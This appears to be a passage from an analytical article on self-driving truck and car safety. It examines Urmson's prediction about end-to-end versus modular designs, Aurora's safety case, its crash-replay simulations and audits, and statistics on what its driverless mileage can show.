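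A structured system can also break a clear rule. Drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus. Waymo recalled its software over the problem that December. A validation layer can enforce this law only if the software recognises the bus's signals and the engineers have encoded the law correctly, including how long the car must wait. Aurora's invariants depend on the same two things. Waymo describes its validation layer as "AI-based", so even that layer may contain parts that engineers can only test statistically.

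### How far have the designs converged?

Urmson predicted that systems sold as end-to-end would not be end-to-end in practice. Waabi partly fits this prediction, since it describes its software as modular. But Urtasun rejected black boxes in 2021, so Waabi is not an example of a company that started with a purely end-to-end system and found it unworkable.

Wayve is a better test of Urmson's argument. It presents its system as one large model, yet its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and in 2024 it described an "Emergency Reflex" that could use extra types of sensor. Understanding AI found no details of how the subsystem works, and expects Wayve to need more parts that it can test separately as it prepares to sell the technology. The subsystem would support Urmson's argument if it can overrule the network according to fixed limits, but not if it is a learned part of the network,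 because it would then contain no rules in his sense.

Three months after Urmson's post, Tesla extended the single network to highways, removing hand-written code although he had expected developers to add it. Musk said at his demonstration that "basically none" of the old C++ remained, so a little may have been left.

Waymo has also moved towards its rivals. It used to rely on many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, but now calls that arrangement "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. Urmson makes nearly the same complaint about end-to-end systems with patches. Aurora's 2025 patent filing, in which the proposer and ranker are trained models with a shared architecture, also suggests that the rivals' approaches are converging. When Bagnell wrote in July 2024 that research groups were adopting Aurora's approach, he listed mostly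 ways of learning from people, such as inverse reinforcement learning and preference data, and did not include invariants.

The companies have converged a good deal on large models whose parts learn together, and at least Waymo, Waabi and Aurora keep some outputs that engineers can read. But the prediction was about written traffic law, and there is much less sign of convergence on that. Waymo has a layer that enforces it, but Waymo never described its system as purely end-to-end. Dragomir Anguelov, who works on Waymo's AI, said in 2025 that there was "no consensus yet" on whether a driving system should be a single component. Whether the prediction holds for Tesla depends on what code, if any, can overrule the network in the cars that now drive without supervision.

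## What the safety case, tests and road record show

Aurora uses a safety case to decide when its trucks are safe enough to drive with nobody aboard in charge. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries have long used the same method. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the company must complete a safety case before it starts driverless operation on public roads, and it writes a separate case for each use. For instance, the case for supervised driving includes claims about how Aurora hires and trains its vehicle operators, and those claims no longer apply once the operator leaves the truck.

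### From a broad claim to a traffic light

Each of these cases argues for a single claim, that Aurora's self-driving vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) lists five claims beneath it, which the company calls principles:

- Proficient: the vehicle drives well in ordinary conditions and in rare ones.
- Fail-safe: it copes with faults, for example by pulling over after a tyre blows out.
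- Continuously improving: Aurora collects data from its vehicles and acts on warning signs, such as a rise in hard braking.
- Resilient: the vehicle withstands attacks, misuse and unavoidable events.
- Trustworthy: the company earns the confidence of the public and regulators, partly through outside review.

In the safety case, invariants and internal predictions belong mostly under "proficient". A truck could have excellent invariants and predictions and still fail its safety case because the brakes had no backup.

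Engineers divide each of the five claims into smaller ones until they can test or inspect each directly. For example, one claim under "proficient" might be that the truck handles junctions with traffic lights. (Aurora's trucks meet some on the seven miles between the highway and the Houston terminal.) That claim depends on two others: that the software reads the light correctly, and that the truck stops when the software reads red. A truck that brakes at 3 m/s² from 45 miles an hour needs about 67 metres to stop. Engineers might therefore require a correct reading from 100 metres away, by day, at night and in rain, with at most one misread in 100,000 approaches (both thresholds are invented for illustration).

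To test how the software reads the light, specialists label recorded footage and engineers compare each new version's output with the labels. Aurora calls such results product evidence. It also wants process evidence, which shows that people produced the results with enough rigour and independence, for example that nobody used the test footage for training. To test the stop itself, engineers can simulate approaches in which the software always reads red and check that the truck never crosses the line.

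A failed test doesn't necessarily stop a launch. Aurora's Safety Review Board, a group of senior managers, can order a fix, reduce the risk in some other way or accept it. So a completed safety case may include risks the company has chosen to accept. This is normal in safety engineering, since no vehicle is free of risk, but an outsider would need to see the thresholds and the accepted risks to judge how demanding the case is.

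### Could an end-to-end system have a safety case?

A pure end-to-end system doesn't produce a separate reading of a traffic light that engineers can check. This seems to support the view that engineers can only build a safety case around learned components with defined tasks and limits.

But the developer of an end-to-end system could support the claim about junctions with statistics for the whole vehicle. Handling about 300,000 red lights without a failure would meet the one-in-100,000 threshold, regardless of how the network works internally. Medical regulators similarly approve some drugs based on trial results, without a full account of how the drugs work.

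Unlike a drug, driving software keeps changing. Retraining a single network to fix its merging may also change how it behaves at red lights, so strictly developers should repeat all 300,000 trials. Aurora can retrain the part that scores merges and keep most of its evidence about how the truck reads traffic lights. It still has to repeat some tests of the whole truck, because a changed part can interact badly with an unchanged one. Aurora also relies on whole-system comparisons for behaviour that no rule covers. In one kind of test, engineers compare when the software would begin a right turn with when expert drivers began it.

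UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case supported by evidence but doesn't prescribe a design. A pure end-to-end system could therefore meet it in principle, so the standard doesn't settle the question in Urmson's favour. The developer of such a system would still have to show that the tests cover the situations that matter, and would have fewer kinds of evidence to show it with. Definite parts make a safety case easier to build and keep up to date, but this doesn't show that they are indispensable.

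Both kinds of developer have too little data on the most dangerous events, because those are the rarest. Aurora has never seen a person lying in a traffic lane on a public road, for example, so it stages the scene on a test track, with people lying lengthwise, crosswise and diagonally in the lane. It tests most other rare events in simulation.

### Replaying 29 fatal crashes

Aurora's best-known simulation covered fatal crashes on its launch route, between Dallas and Houston. *Preventing fatal collisions*, by Aurora's chief safety officer, Nat Beuse (2023), examines crashes from 2018 to 2022 that involved human-driven Class 8 trucks, the heaviest class. Engineers recreated the crashes from the available data and put the Aurora Driver in control of the vehicle that had started each one. They could do this for 29 crashes, and the software avoided all of them. Beuse concluded that with the Aurora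 Driver in control, "none of these fatal collisions would have occurred".

That claim is stronger than the test supports. Aurora's *Preventing fatal collisions*, a post on similar simulations for California, includes a disclaimer that engineers used and varied details from police reports, so the simulated crash may differ from the real one. A police report is unlikely to record exactly when a car began to drift or how much grip the road had, and small changes in either can decide whether a truck stops in time. Even with perfect reconstructions, 29 successes out of 29 would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 10% in crashes of this kind. Aurora also ran versions with different speeds and positions, which should help, but Beuse reports "consistently strong performance" in those without giving a pass rate.

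The test was also easier because Aurora's software replaced the driver who started each crash. A driver who starts a fatal crash has often done something that software wouldn't do, such as falling asleep. It is harder to avoid a crash that someone else has started. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, tested both roles with passenger cars. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, but only 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react. Aurora has a figure for the first role, 29 out of 29, but none for the second.

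The larger problem is that a collection of human crashes can't include the new kinds of crash a self-driving truck might cause. Human drivers have passed millions of shadows, trailers and oddly placed signs between Dallas and Houston without incident, so those moments aren't in the sample. If the software mistook a shadow, trailer or sign for an obstacle and braked hard in front of a car, simulating past crashes wouldn't reveal the error.

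Aurora recognises the general problem. Its safety engineers sort situations by whether they are known and whether the truck can handle them safely, and in the 2025 report the company calls situations that are both unknown and unsafe "the core challenge". It gives the example of a developer who had never thought of trucks carrying wind turbine blades. Engineers look for such gaps through brainstorming, road and track tests, and thousands of variations on a federal list of crash types. The list is useful but also consists of crashes that human drivers have had.

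### Very fast motorcycles

Urmson says Aurora's engineers also tested the system against motorcycles running red lights at very high speed, and found faults in both the simulator and the perception software.

At 120 miles an hour, a motorcycle covers about 54 metres a second. If a building hides the motorcycle on a side road until it is 50 metres from the junction, the truck has less than a second to detect it and react. Perception software may also treat a correct speed measurement as an error because it has learned that road users rarely move so fast.

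Internal predictions should help engineers tell the two kinds of fault apart. Engineers can compare the software's estimate of the motorcycle's speed with the speed they set in the simulator. If the estimate was wrong even though the sensor data was realistic, the fault is in perception. If the simulated sensors produced data that real ones never would, the simulator needs fixing, and engineers should also doubt the truck's earlier successes at similar speeds.

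This test counts in Aurora's favour because the engineers were looking for failures and found some. It also shows why simulator results need checking against the road. But Urmson's account is an anecdote, and he doesn't give the number of runs or the failure rate before and after the repairs. Beuse describes one comparable event on the road, in which the Aurora Driver predicted that another vehicle would run a red light and waited for it to pass before pulling away. He doesn't mention the vehicle's speed.

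### Outside auditors

Aurora has twice paid outsiders to examine its safety work. In June 2024 it hired the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its safety management system, which is how the company reports, investigates and makes decisions about risks. Over two months the auditors read documents and interviewed Urmson and some employees, and they gave a favourable verdict. The audit did not assess how well the truck drives.

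The second audit, by Edge Case, a Pittsburgh company that assesses autonomous systems, dealt more directly with driving. Edge Case announced in June 2026 that it had spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case. It examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of claims that it chose itself. It measured them against UL 4600 and other standards, and concluded that the case was well structured, "substantively aligned with industry best practices" and actively maintained.

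Checking a sample of claims is a better way to find common faults than rare ones. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims and the auditors pick 50 at random. If 50 of the 1,000 have poor evidence, the auditors have about a 93% chance of picking at least one of those. If only one claim is unsound, they have a 5% chance of picking it. Edge Case's result is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread carelessness, but much weaker evidence that no single serious error remains. Auditors can improve the odds by concentrating on claims where an error would be most dangerous, but the announcement leaves out how many claims Edge Case sampled and how it chose them. It also mentions no weaknesses, and it would be surprising if a review of this size had found none.

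Aurora commissioned the work, and Urmson sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in choosing projects or in reviewing or influencing its reports. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the auditors still know that a favourable report would please a client and a director of their company. A regulator or insurer could get a more convincing result by choosing the auditor and publishing the full findings.

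### Driverless miles and the people aboard

Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. A couple of weeks later the truck maker PACCAR, which owns Kenworth and Peterbilt, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora agreed but still called the trips driverless because the observers were not responsible for driving.

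The mileage grew slowly at first. Three trucks drove more than 20,000 driverless miles in the first months, according to *Autonomous trucking developments*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. Aurora passed 100,000 miles in October 2025, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and 250,000 in January 2026. It reported more than 370,000 by April in its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The company later reported nearly 440,000 by the end of June, again with no collision attributed to the Aurora Driver.

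Nearly all of the 440,000 miles must have been driven with an observer aboard. When Aurora reported the 370,000 miles, it was still preparing the trucks that would run "without a partner-requested observer". It launched them in July on a network of 10 driverless routes, using International trucks that the engineering firm Roush had converted. Only miles from the first weeks after that launch could have been driven without an observer. On July 29 Urmson said that 25 trucks were operating and that only "a handful" were the new model. A day earlier, PACCAR's chief executive had said that the company did not plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks yet.

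Miles driven with an observer in the cab still have some value as evidence, because the software did the driving. But the observer might take over just before a crash, and the trip would then count toward the mileage but not the collisions. To interpret the record, an outsider would need to know how often observers intervened and what would have happened if they hadn't. Aurora already does this kind of analysis for its supervised trucks, by replaying an operator's intervention in simulation.

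The claim also covers only "attributed" collisions, so Aurora could still report zero if a car hit one of its trucks from behind and the company blamed the car's driver. The May 2026 letter gives no total for collisions of every kind, so readers can't tell from the zero whether others occurred. In 2023 Aurora described a collision involving one of its trucks during supervised driving, with a vehicle operator aboard.

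Aurora must report certain crashes to federal and state regulators, which gives outsiders one way to check its claim. But OOIDA, an association of independent truckers, told the US Department of Transportation that "mostly voluntary" reporting leaves truckers and the public without enough information about safety, according to its magazine, Land Line. To work out a crash rate, outsiders also need to know how many miles the trucks drove and in what conditions.

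### How much 440,000 miles can show

In his 2023 testimony to Congress, Urmson put American truck traffic at 300 billion miles a year, citing federal statistics from 2020. With a round figure of 500,000 truck crashes a year, an average truck would have the following number of crashes in 440,000 miles:

440,000 × 500,000 / 300,000,000,000 ≈ 0.73

If crashes happen independently, an average human driver would have about a 48% chance (e^(−0.73)) of matching a record of zero crashes over that distance.

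Even this comparison makes Aurora look better than it should, because the 500,000 crashes include those that other drivers caused. The average also covers city streets, ice and storms, while Aurora's trucks avoid icy roads and drive mostly on motorways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile. The table shows how the result changes if motorways have half the average crash rate and the truck is to blame for half of its crashes. Both figures are illustrative, not measured.

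| Comparison | Expected crashes in 440,000 miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| All truck crashes, average roads | 0.73 | 48% |
| All truck crashes, motorways | 0.37 | 69% |
| Crashes the truck causes, motorways | 0.18 | 83% |

Crash statistics usually leave out minor bumps that nobody reports to the police. If Aurora's count of zero includes those bumps, its record is somewhat better than the table suggests.

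The record rules out a very dangerous system. With no crashes in 440,000 miles, and ignoring who is to blame, we can be 95% confident that the true crash rate is less than about four times the average. Aurora would need about 1.8 million miles without a crash to show with the same confidence that its rate is below average.

Aurora's supervised driving could provide a larger sample. By the end of April 2026, its trucks had driven more than 5.3 million commercial miles in all, a distance over which average driving would produce about nine crashes. Outsiders could learn far more from a full count of collisions on those miles, and of interventions that prevented a collision according to simulation, than from the driverless total.

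Neither total shows whether the invariants made a difference, because the record has no comparison group of trucks that drove the same routes without them.

The driverless sample could grow quickly. In July Urmson expected to have a couple of hundred trucks operating by the end of 2026, and the trucks Aurora runs for the carrier Werner already average more than 4,000 miles a week. At that pace, 200 trucks would cover 1.8 million miles in just over two weeks. Assessing deaths would take much longer. Beuse says crashes involving large trucks kill about 5,000 people a year, or one for every 60 million miles, so the same fleet would need more than four years without a death to show that it was safer than average.
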